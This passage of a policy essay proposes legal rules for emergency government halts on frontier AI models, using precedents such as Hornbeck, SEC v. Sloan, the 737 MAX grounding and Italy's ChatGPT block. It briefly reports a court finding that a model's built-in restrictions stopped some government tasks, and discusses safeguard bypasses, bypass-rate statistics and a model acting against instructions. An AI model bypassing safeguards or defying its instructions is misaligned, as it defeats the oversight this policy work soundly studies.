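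Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order. On 12 July he withdrew the first moratorium and imposed a second one with the same scope and a fuller explanation. The government pointed to 618 new documents, but Feldman noted that material available before 28 May had anticipated nearly every statement in the new order. If so, Salazar could have explained the first order much better. He lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early.

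The companies then asked for their legal costs. In February 2011, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), Feldman held the Interior Department in contempt. He objected that the department had told the industry and the Senate that a new moratorium was coming without first asking him to send the case back to it. He later awarded them about $530,000.

An appeal court reversed this by two votes to one. Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, reasoned that the injunction rested only on a failure to explain the first moratorium, so it did not forbid a new one, even an identical one. The case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that Salazar lacked the power to suspend drilling. The dissenting judge, Jennifer Elrod, feared that the decision would encourage people to find creative ways around court orders.

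Hornbeck gained very little by winning. The first moratorium was out of force for 20 days, and at least one industry executive took an official's warning about the second as a signal not to spend money on restarting. A duty to explain cannot restrain a government that has the power to act and is determined to use it, so the statute must also limit the power itself.

A sufficient explanation in May 2010 would have answered six questions, all of which also apply to a halt on a model.

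| Question | What Salazar could have stated | What an AI oversight body could state |
|---|---|---|
| Why these targets? | The equipment that the 33 rigs shared with Deepwater Horizon | The test result for each version of the model that the order covers |
| Why this boundary? | Rigs have to float beyond 500 feet, and why floating rigs are riskier | The published threshold and the measured value |
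| Why this long? | The time needed to install and inspect safety equipment | The time needed for a second test or a repair |
| Why nothing milder? | Why suspending rigs one by one would not work | Why blocking a single ability would not work |
| What will it cost? | The jobs and energy lost, compared with the damage from another spill | The effect on hospitals and other users, compared with the danger |
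| Do the experts agree? | Which recommendations they supported and which they rejected | The evaluators' own view, including any disagreement |

### The legal minimum

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Under the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can skip this consultation if it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but the agency must still include that finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule. An order against a single developer usually isn't a rule, so the consultation requirement would not apply to it.

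Courts can still set aside an order that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", the standard Feldman used. The agency must have examined the relevant data and shown a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The order fails if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges may not replace the agency's judgement with their own, and they accept an unclear explanation if they can follow the reasoning. But they generally disregard reasons the agency's lawyers think of afterwards.

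None of this clearly applied to the June 2026 letter, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions on court review. The Constitution still provides some protection. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order requiring a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. It held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. A tripwire statute should itself require officials to explain their orders, so that they cannot avoid doing so by choosing a different legal basis.

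The European Union's founding treaties require every legal act to state its reasons, and this would apply to a Commission decision to withdraw a model. The EU's Court of Justice applied the requirement to urgent measures in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of financing terrorism. A freeze has to come as a surprise, or the owner will move the money. The court therefore held in 2008 that the authorities could give their reasons with the decision or as swiftly as possible afterwards. In 2013 it added that the reasons must be individual, specific and concrete, and that one sufficiently detailed and well-supported reason can be enough to support the decision. That rule suits a halt order because the oversight body can begin with its best evidence and leave out weaker grounds.

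### Whether explanations win acceptance

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people judge authorities largely by how they make decisions. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) lists four norms of fair procedure that Tyler identified: the people affected have a say, and the decision-maker is neutral, treats them with respect and takes their interests into account.

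Gulevich and her colleagues combined 69 samples totalling 50,814 respondents and found a correlation of 0.43 between how fair people considered a political procedure and how favourably they viewed the authorities or decisions involved. For particular rules and decisions the correlation was 0.40, so perceived fairness statistically accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in attitudes. The results differed widely between studies.

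A correlation can't show that fairness causes acceptance, because people who like a decision also tend to call the procedure fair. In 27 Swedish experiments, acceptance depended about twice as much on whether people got the outcome they wanted as on how the decision was made.

Explanations appear to help most when the news is bad. *To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fairly people thought they had been treated and how they responded, with larger effects after unfavourable outcomes. QIC-WD's *Organizational Justice* quotes its estimate that employees are 43 percent less likely to retaliate against a decision, through anything from complaints and anger to theft, if they receive an adequate explanation. But an inadequate explanation may be worse than none, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses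 Over Justifications*, so a vague reference to national security could do more harm than silence.

Excuses worked better than justifications. In *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) define an excuse as admitting that something bad happened but denying responsibility for it. Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the action was right or not so bad. An automatic hold gives the oversight body an honest excuse, since the legislature set the threshold and the model reached it. An official who orders a halt at their own discretion has to justify it, which is harder. The excuse works only if people believe it, so it would fail if the agency had chosen the test to get a particular result.

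Most of this research concerns workers who lost colleagues to layoffs, took a pay cut or had a request refused. A frontier developer has billions of dollars at stake and lawyers to represent it. Studies of regulated organisations are less encouraging. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) surveyed 341 chief executives of small Australian organisations and found only mixed support for the idea that fair treatment improves compliance. Of the aspects of fairness it measured, only control was significantly related to changes in compliance. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked managers about hypothetical situations and found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only to those who dealt directly with regulators.

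These findings suggest that a developer will care less about a well-written notice than about reaching an official who understands the test and can arrange to repeat it. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. This is some evidence that a developer would tolerate a well-explained halt, though a company risks little by saying so while objecting to one that was not well explained.

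The general public may be easier to persuade. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023), in *Det är inte över förrän det är över*, studied school closures, a decision that many people resent. Their two survey experiments with Swedish adults suggest that authorities can make a decision more legitimate by how they explain it, hear objections and soften its effects afterwards, whatever happened beforehand. This is encouraging for emergency halts, which leave no time for a prior hearing. But the respondents were answering a survey about a school, which is very different from losing a model that their business depends on.

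### Secret evidence

The public should not see the technique behind a bypass or any trade secrets in a test report. The developer can see both, because it needs to know about the bypass to fix it and already knows its own secrets. An oversight body could still tell the public how serious the problem is by publishing a severity rating, such as the standard one Maldonado wants Congress to establish.

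Being fair to the developer is harder when the evidence comes from spies or a rival's confidential data. Courts and governments have three main ways to handle such evidence.

| Method | Who sees the full evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted summary | The oversight body | The officials who issued the order choose what to leave out |
| Security-cleared advocate | A lawyer who acts in the developer's interest, and the judge | The lawyer usually can't discuss the evidence with the developer after seeing it |
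| Closed evidence before a judge | The judge and the government's lawyers | Nobody challenges the government's account |

Hornbeck shows how misleading an official summary can be. The public learned from the experts themselves that they had not endorsed the moratorium. Evaluators who test a model should likewise have a legal right to say publicly whether the oversight body's summary is fair, even if they can't reveal what it omits.

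British courts use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in national security cases. Their main difficulty is that the person they represent may have an innocent explanation but can't offer it, because that person never hears the accusation. With a frontier model, the developer's engineers might see at once that a test result came from a faulty setup, while a lawyer would not. The advocate should therefore have help from a security-cleared engineer, and should send the developer written technical questions after a judge has checked that they reveal nothing secret.

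A judge who sees the evidence without an advocate for the developer has to find the weaknesses in the government's case unaided. This makes sense for a narrow point, such as the identity of an informant, but not for deciding whether a model is dangerous. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights set a minimum standard for such cases when it held that detained terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively, even if the evidence itself stays secret.

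That minimum could force a government to choose between revealing an intelligence source and letting a dangerous model back online. A reasonable compromise would let secret evidence support a hold of about 14 days but require the government to disclose the substance of its case before a court extends the hold.

### A notice in three stages

The first notice can be short if the oversight body has a published threshold and a certified test result. For example:

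> The AI Safety Agency orders Company A to stop offering Model B to the public from 6 p.m. on 3 March. An independent laboratory found on 2 March that Model B completed the network-attack test in 4 of 10 attempts, above the published threshold of 3. Blocking this ability would not be enough, because the laboratory bypassed the block. The 40 hospitals on the attached list may continue to use the model. This order ends on 17 March unless a court extends it, or earlier if a repaired version scores below 3 in a repeat test. Company A may challenge the order in court immediately.

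A statute could require the rest in two further stages.

| Deadline | What the developer receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| With the order | The legal basis, the model and activities covered, the test result and threshold, the end date, the reopening condition, how to appeal, and a technical contact | The same notice, without any dangerous detail |
| Within 72 hours | The full test report, including discarded attempts; the method of any bypass; why milder measures would not work; a list of the kinds of evidence withheld | A severity rating, a summary with the evaluators' view of its fairness, and advice for customers |
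| Within 30 days | The complete record, apart from evidence a judge has agreed to keep secret, and answers to the developer's objections | Whether later tests confirmed the danger, what the halt cost, where experts disagreed, and when a judge will reconsider the remaining secrecy |

These deadlines are demanding but realistic. In 2022 the Canadian government gave Parliament its reasons two days after declaring an emergency. Salazar took 45 days to produce a fuller explanation, apparently based mostly on material he had at the start. The 30-day statement should be compulsory even if the halt has ended by then, because otherwise the oversight body would never have to account for a short halt.

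Later notices may add detail but should not change the grounds for the order. If the oversight body discovers a different danger, it should issue a new order with its own reasons, so that the condition the developer must meet doesn't keep changing. The statute should also let judges consider the 72-hour statement, since American courts might otherwise disregard it as an explanation that came too late.

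If the oversight body misses a deadline, the law should require a court to give it one more day to produce its reasons and to lift the halt if it still has none. Ending the halt automatically could put a dangerous model back online because of a late document, but without any penalty the deadline would be meaningless. Feldman's injunction gave the Interior Department no time to improve its explanation while the moratorium stayed in force, and 20 days later the department issued the same moratorium again.

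## Reviewing, ending and lifting the order

When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it decided only that the models could return. No court or other outside body ruled on whether the order had been lawful, whether it should have lasted 18 days, or whether officials had used the power well. A tripwire law should specify who makes each of these decisions.

| Job | Question | Decider | Who has to prove the case |
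|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review | Did the oversight body have the power and evidence the rule requires? | A judge, within days | Oversight body |
| Renewal or expiry | Is there enough evidence to continue past the end date? | A court, after hearing both sides | Oversight body |
| Resumption | Has the developer removed the danger? | Independent testers | Developer |
| Inquiry | Did officials use the power well, and should the rule change? | Someone outside the oversight body, afterwards | Nobody; the investigator collects the evidence |

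Whether a halt was lawful when ordered is a separate question from whether it should continue. A halt that was lawful on the first day may have no basis by the tenth if a second test comes back negative. A developer may also fix a flaw and get its model back even though the halt was unlawful from the start.

### Renewal on the same facts

An expiry date does little if the agency can issue the same order again, as with the National Emergencies Act. US law lets the SEC suspend trading in a share for up to ten days without a hearing. In November 1973 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of issuing misleading press releases, and kept issuing new ten-day orders until January 1975. It began again in April 1975, this time because it suspected manipulation of the share price, and issued 37 orders in a row.

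In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could suspend trading for at most ten days over any single set of circumstances. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, argued his own case. The SEC argued that no single order exceeded ten days and that it reconsidered the public interest with each one. Elsewhere in the same law, however, Congress had required notice and a hearing for longer suspensions. The ten days were meant to give the agency time to prepare slower remedies, such as an injunction.

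The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence to obtain, but it had sought one against Canadian Javelin at the start of the first series of suspensions. The judges added that the agency could publish its reasons after ten days and let investors decide. In a separate opinion, Justice Brennan noted that the SEC had used its ten-day power to keep one security suspended for 13 years.

The ruling left room for a new order if the agency discovered a new scheme, so a drafter has to define what counts as new. The SEC offered three grounds for its second series of orders, but the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that 34 of them still had no ground of their own. For a frontier model, a different dangerous ability or a later incident should count as new, but a repeat of the same test or a new description of the same bypass should not. Further evidence about the original danger belongs in an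 application to a court.

Sloan got his ruling two years after the last suspension ended. The judges still heard the case because such orders expire before anyone can finish litigating them, and this one was likely to recur. A tripwire law should likewise guarantee that any developer or customer who wants a ruling on a halt can get one after it ends.

The Clean Air Act is an example of how to write the rule into a statute. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act against pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The EPA must try to confirm its information and should normally ask a court to stop the polluter. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, the EPA can issue an order itself. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues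 for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

The EPA therefore cannot renew the order alone and has to go to court while the order is still in force. Requiring a judge makes renewal harder, as Ackerman's escalator does by requiring more votes. *Part 1*, Adashek's history of the provision, reports that the EPA has seldom used the power, so there is little experience of how well it works.

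Both 60 days and the 45 days in the FRONTIER Act would be too long for an emergency halt on a frontier model. But a single day, which is how long the EPA's orders lasted until 1990 unless the agency sued (48 hours) or a court allowed more, would be too short to run a second test on a model. The 14-day hold proposed earlier leaves time for one.

### What judges could test in the supply-chain cases

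The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how American judges review a sudden security measure against an AI developer. Defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

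On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and days later formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Everyone else could still use Claude, so the designation was not a halt order. Because it rested on two similar statutes, Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

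| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |
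| Evidence of risk | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | Ample, since built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing some government tasks |
| Motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand, because nothing was urgent | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied largely on facts that a judge can check without understanding AI:

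- The whole case against Anthropic was a four-page memo, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation.
- Regulations assigned the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. The official who wrote it was instead the one negotiating Anthropic's contract.
- Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing showed that anyone had considered one.
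- On 17 March the official declared that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. A week later, his next declaration no longer mentioned this.
- Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had suggested forcing it to supply Claude because it was essential to national security.

The court also rejected the technical claim that Anthropic could alter or disable models already running on military systems. This claim was easy to judge because Anthropic explained why it could not do so, and the government offered no evidence that it could. A dispute over a model's test results would be harder to judge because there would be experts on both sides.

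Judges are less well placed to assess how likely a danger is. At the Washington hearing, one of them called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If nobody can predict what a model will do, a judge has little basis for calling an official's fear unreasonable. But this is true of every frontier model, so this reasoning could justify halting any of them. With a published threshold, the judge can decide a narrower question, such as whether the model passed the attack test in four of ten attempts.

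A developer can't count on a court to suspend a halt while the case continues, either. In April, the Washington judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a conflict, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. A court would similarly weigh a halted developer's losses against public safety. An early expiry date therefore protects the developer more reliably than a right to ask for interim relief.

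The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement, because a risk from "any person" is easier to show than a risk from an "adversary". But the courts also disagreed about motive and notice. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had excluded the company over a contract term, while the California court found that public criticism had turned a contract dispute into a punishment. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit took key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own words supported different ones.

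On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not yet answered on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. The designation the court upheld remains in force, so Anthropic's victory in California has not reopened Pentagon contracts to it. An AI statute should prevent this by sending every challenge to one court and barring a second emergency measure on the same facts under any other law.

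### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation has a better record than AI of setting conditions for a return to service. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the crashes had a common cause.

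The FAA's order, like Lutnick's letter, was to last until the agency changed or withdrew it. The return took 20 months:

1. Boeing redesigned the software to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once per event.
2. FAA pilots found another computer fault in a simulator in June 2019, and a review later raised concerns about wiring. Boeing had to fix both.
3. FAA pilots flew certification tests in the summer of 2020.
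4. In August 2020 the FAA published its proposed conditions and gave the public 45 days to comment.
5. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union joined the FAA in evaluating the new pilot training.
6. On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted the grounding and issued a directive. Each aircraft needed new software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a check flight, and pilots needed new training.

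The FAA set the conditions, and Boeing had to show that it had met them. The FAA checked Boeing's evidence with help from outside experts, but other countries did not simply accept its decision. The FAA had damaged its credibility by delegating much of the original certification to Boeing. Europe cleared the aircraft in January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

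The verification had flaws too. In December 2020 a US Senate committee reported that Boeing staff had coached test pilots during a simulator exercise meant to measure their reaction times. The FAA had also taken nearly 17 months to publish a full list of conditions, and for much of that time Boeing kept predicting a return to service that didn't happen when predicted.

A later grounding was much shorter because the condition for lifting it was simple. A panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Eighteen days later it approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed.

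### What would count as proof for an AI model

When Anthropic called for a global pause in June, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, argued in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that a pause without exit conditions is merely a deferral. He asked what safety research would have to achieve before work resumed, and who would verify it. A halt on one model is easier to end than a global pause, because the order can name the danger that the developer has to remove.

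AI engineers can seldom trace a model's behaviour to a part they can replace, whereas aircraft engineers could trace the 737 MAX crashes to a sensor and a piece of software. The proof needed to lift the order therefore has to cover what the model does and how well the controls around it work.

| Reason for the halt | Proof that would justify a return |
|---|---|
| Users can bypass a safeguard | Independent testers fail to get through with the reported method and with variants the developer has not seen |
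| The model has a dangerous ability | It scores below the threshold in a repeat test, or safeguards reliably block the ability and the developer keeps control of the weights |
| The model acted against instructions | The developer explains the incident if it can, and shows that its controls would stop a repeat even if the model tried again |

Statistics can tell testers how many attacks to try. If a bypass really works with probability q, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below q, the testers therefore need

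(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 / q.

If a bypass fails in all of about 300 attempts, that would show it works less than 1 percent of the time. Showing that it works less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. The result applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, so the testers need to invent their own variants.

By the same arithmetic, if a bypass works 1 percent of the time, an attacker who can try it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but that may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. A reopening condition should therefore also require the developer to detect repeated attempts and cut off the accounts behind them.

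The developer should have to prove that it has met the condition, because it knows the model and controls the repair. But it should bear this burden only after a court has confirmed the danger. Until then, the oversight body has to justify the halt, and if it cannot, the model returns without any repair.

Testers may discover other problems during the halt, as the FAA did with the wiring. A regulator can't ignore them, but it shouldn't quietly add them to the list. A new danger should extend the halt only if it reaches a published threshold of its own.

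An airliner is still worth flying after 20 months on the ground, but a halted AI model would be obsolete by then, so slow verification would amount to a permanent ban. The oversight body should therefore have a deadline for checking a repair. The model can return in stages, starting with vetted users, as Mythos 5 did.

### Paying for mistaken halts

In March 1989 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that someone had poisoned Chilean fruit. American inspectors found traces of cyanide in two grapes, and the government kept Chilean fruit off the market for several days. The inspectors found no more poisoned fruit. Growers blamed a laboratory error and sued over losses they estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim in 1995 because US law protects officials' policy judgements from such suits.

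Europe handled a similar mistake differently. In 2011 officials in Hamburg wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of *E. coli*, which investigators later traced to sprouts. The European Union paid more than €200 million to vegetable growers whose sales had collapsed, without requiring them to prove negligence.

The usual argument against compensating people for losses from a halt is that officials will hesitate to order one. The UK Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2013, when it declined to make the financial regulator promise to cover outsiders' losses from a freezing order, reasoning that fear of liability could deter a public body from enforcing the law. The argument is plausible, but it depends on who pays. An oversight body that pays for false alarms from its own budget, and gains nothing when it prevents a disaster, will seldom halt anything. If nobody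 pays, the body has little reason to consider the losses a halt causes others.

A central fund would reduce both problems. The oversight body would publish what each halt cost the fund but would pay nothing from its own budget. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, short holds followed by confirmed halts cost about 1,640 in total, of which about 740 came from stopping safe models. Compensating everyone harmed by those false alarms would take less than a fifth of the 4,050 in losses the policy averted.

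Compensation from the fund should depend on the kind of mistake. If a hold was unlawful or careless, the developer should recover its proven losses. If a hold followed the rule but the model turned out to be safe, customers could receive a fixed daily payment, financed by the levy on developers. The developer itself should get nothing for a lawful hold of up to 14 days, since it can plan for one and reduce the damage by preparing narrower measures. It should also lose any claim if it hid test results.

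### A timetable from hour 0 to day 90

Suppose a laboratory certifies that a model has passed the published threshold on a network-attack test.

| Time | Decider | Decision or duty | Default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Independent laboratory | Certifies the result; the oversight body sends the first notice, with an end date and a reopening condition | The hold starts on certification |
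| Hour 48 | Duty judge | Checks on paper that the result, the model and the measure match the published rule | The hold continues |
| Hour 72 | Oversight body | Gives the developer the full test report | A judge allows one more day, then lifts the hold |
| Day 7 | Second laboratory | Reports the confirming test | The oversight body cannot seek a longer halt until it has a positive result |
| Day 10 | Oversight body | Releases the model or asks a court for a longer halt | The hold ends on day 14 |
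| Day 14 | Court | Hears both sides, then ends the hold, orders a halt until day 90 at the latest, or takes up to 14 more days | The hold ends |
| Day 28 | Court | Gives its ruling, if it took more time | The hold shrinks to a block on the tested ability until the court rules |
| Day 30 | Oversight body | Publishes the full explanation, even if the halt is over | A judge allows one more day, then lifts any remaining halt |
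| 10 days after the developer reports a repair | Independent testers | Decide whether the model meets the reopening condition | A judge decides within three days whether vetted users may have access |
| Day 75 | Oversight body | Applies to continue the restriction under ordinary law, if the danger remains | The halt ends on day 90 |
| Day 90 | Court | After a full hearing, ends the halt or continues it until the developer meets the condition | The halt continues for up to 14 days if the oversight body applied in time; otherwise it ends |
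| Day 90, or the end of the halt if earlier | Outside reviewer | Begins an inquiry and reports within six months | The inquiry begins automatically |

The court deadlines are tight but realistic. The California judge blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and Feldman ruled in *Hornbeck* after 15. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to decide Anthropic's emergency motion, the most this timetable allows.

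Most of the defaults favour release, as in the short hold proposed earlier. By day 28, however, a second test has also come back positive. It would be reckless to restore the whole model because a judge was slow, so the timetable keeps the tested ability blocked and lets users have the rest back.

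## Why interventions are reversed and what makes them last

Even if deadlines and judges make a halt fair, an election or a lobbying campaign can still lead to its reversal. Reversals have five main causes, and a reversal from any of them can correct a mistake or undo a sound decision.

| Cause | Example | When it corrects a mistake | When it exposes bad design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal defect | A court annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI in 2026 | The authority lacked the power it used | The law left unclear who had the power |
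| Change of government | President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI | Voters wanted a different policy | The rule depended on one person's signature |
| Concentrated costs and lobbying | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 | The companies' objections are right | The companies that pay are organised, and the public that benefits is not |
| Visible false alarms | China dropped its circuit breaker within a week | The threshold was too low | Nobody had told people to expect false alarms |
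| Fear of losing to rivals | The White House cut back an order on AI testing before signing it in June 2026 | The measure helps rivals without reducing the danger | The rule binds only one company or country |

The veto of SB 1047 was not strictly a reversal, since the bill never took effect, but this section includes it because a law already in force would face the same pressures.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

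On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A breach ten days earlier had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave out inaccurate information about them, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

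Within two weeks the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. The notice, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023), gave OpenAI until 30 April to publish a clear privacy notice, add an age check and let people object to the use of their data. OpenAI also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI said it had met the conditions.

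Italy ended its intervention as planned rather than reversing it, and in that respect it did better than the US government did in June 2026. But some of the conditions were due only after ChatGPT was back. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign by 15 May, and the authority later accused it of failing to do so. By then the authority had given up its main means of pressure. A reopening order that leaves some duties for later should set a penalty for missing them.

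The block was disruptive, but people adapted quickly. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) later estimated the immediate fall in productivity at only 8.7 percent.

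The legal trouble concerned a later, separate decision. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data and ordered another information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The reason was a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent its unfinished case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge replied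 that a court would then have to examine the violations before it knew who had the power to punish them.

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. But in *Establish, Then Escape*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland has power over conduct from before the subsidiary's recognition, PPC Land reports. If it doesn't, they think nobody can punish that conduct. They also warn that other companies could launch in Europe first and choose their regulator once investigations have begun. A single judge issued the ruling, and a higher court may disagree.

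If the judge read the law correctly, the judge was right to annul the fine. But a law that lets the accused company change who decides its case is badly designed. Under a tripwire statute, the authority with jurisdiction when a hold begins should keep it, even if the developer later restructures. The statute should also include an exception, already found in EU privacy law, that lets any national authority take temporary measures when the need is urgent.

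### An order revoked and a bill vetoed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The same document rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

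The stated reasons for the revocation were economic and political. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership. Three days after the revocation, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

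The White House cited no evidence that the danger had diminished, so the reversal reflected a change of priorities, which an elected government is entitled to make. Biden's rule was vulnerable because it was an executive order, which a president can cancel alone, while repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress. Biden had little choice but to use an order, since Congress had passed no comparable law.

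Some of the policy survived. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models before release, through a process that began under Biden. In June 2026, Trump himself signed an order inviting developers to submit their models for review.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Bustamante writes in a European legal newsletter that the bill's sponsor amended it heavily on industry advice and dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two thirds needed to override him.

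In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

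Newsom had a point about the threshold, since cost and computing power are only loosely tied to danger. But if small models may be dangerous too, that is as good a reason to widen the bill as to veto it. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many technology companies, including OpenAI, had also fought the bill. The companies could see what it would cost them, while its benefit was spread across everyone in the state and consisted of protection from a catastrophe that might never happen. That imbalance favours lobbyists even when their arguments are weak, though Newsom's veto message doesn't show how far they influenced him.

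Supporters of SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, called Governor Newsom's veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a California State Senate press release. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents, a duty that was easier to enact than the shutdown requirement.

### What false alarms do to a warning system

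An oversight body that follows a sensible threshold will often halt safe models, so it needs to know whether people stop listening after repeated false alarms. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The study suggests that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, because the harm from the extra false alarms would roughly cancel out the benefit of the extra warnings.

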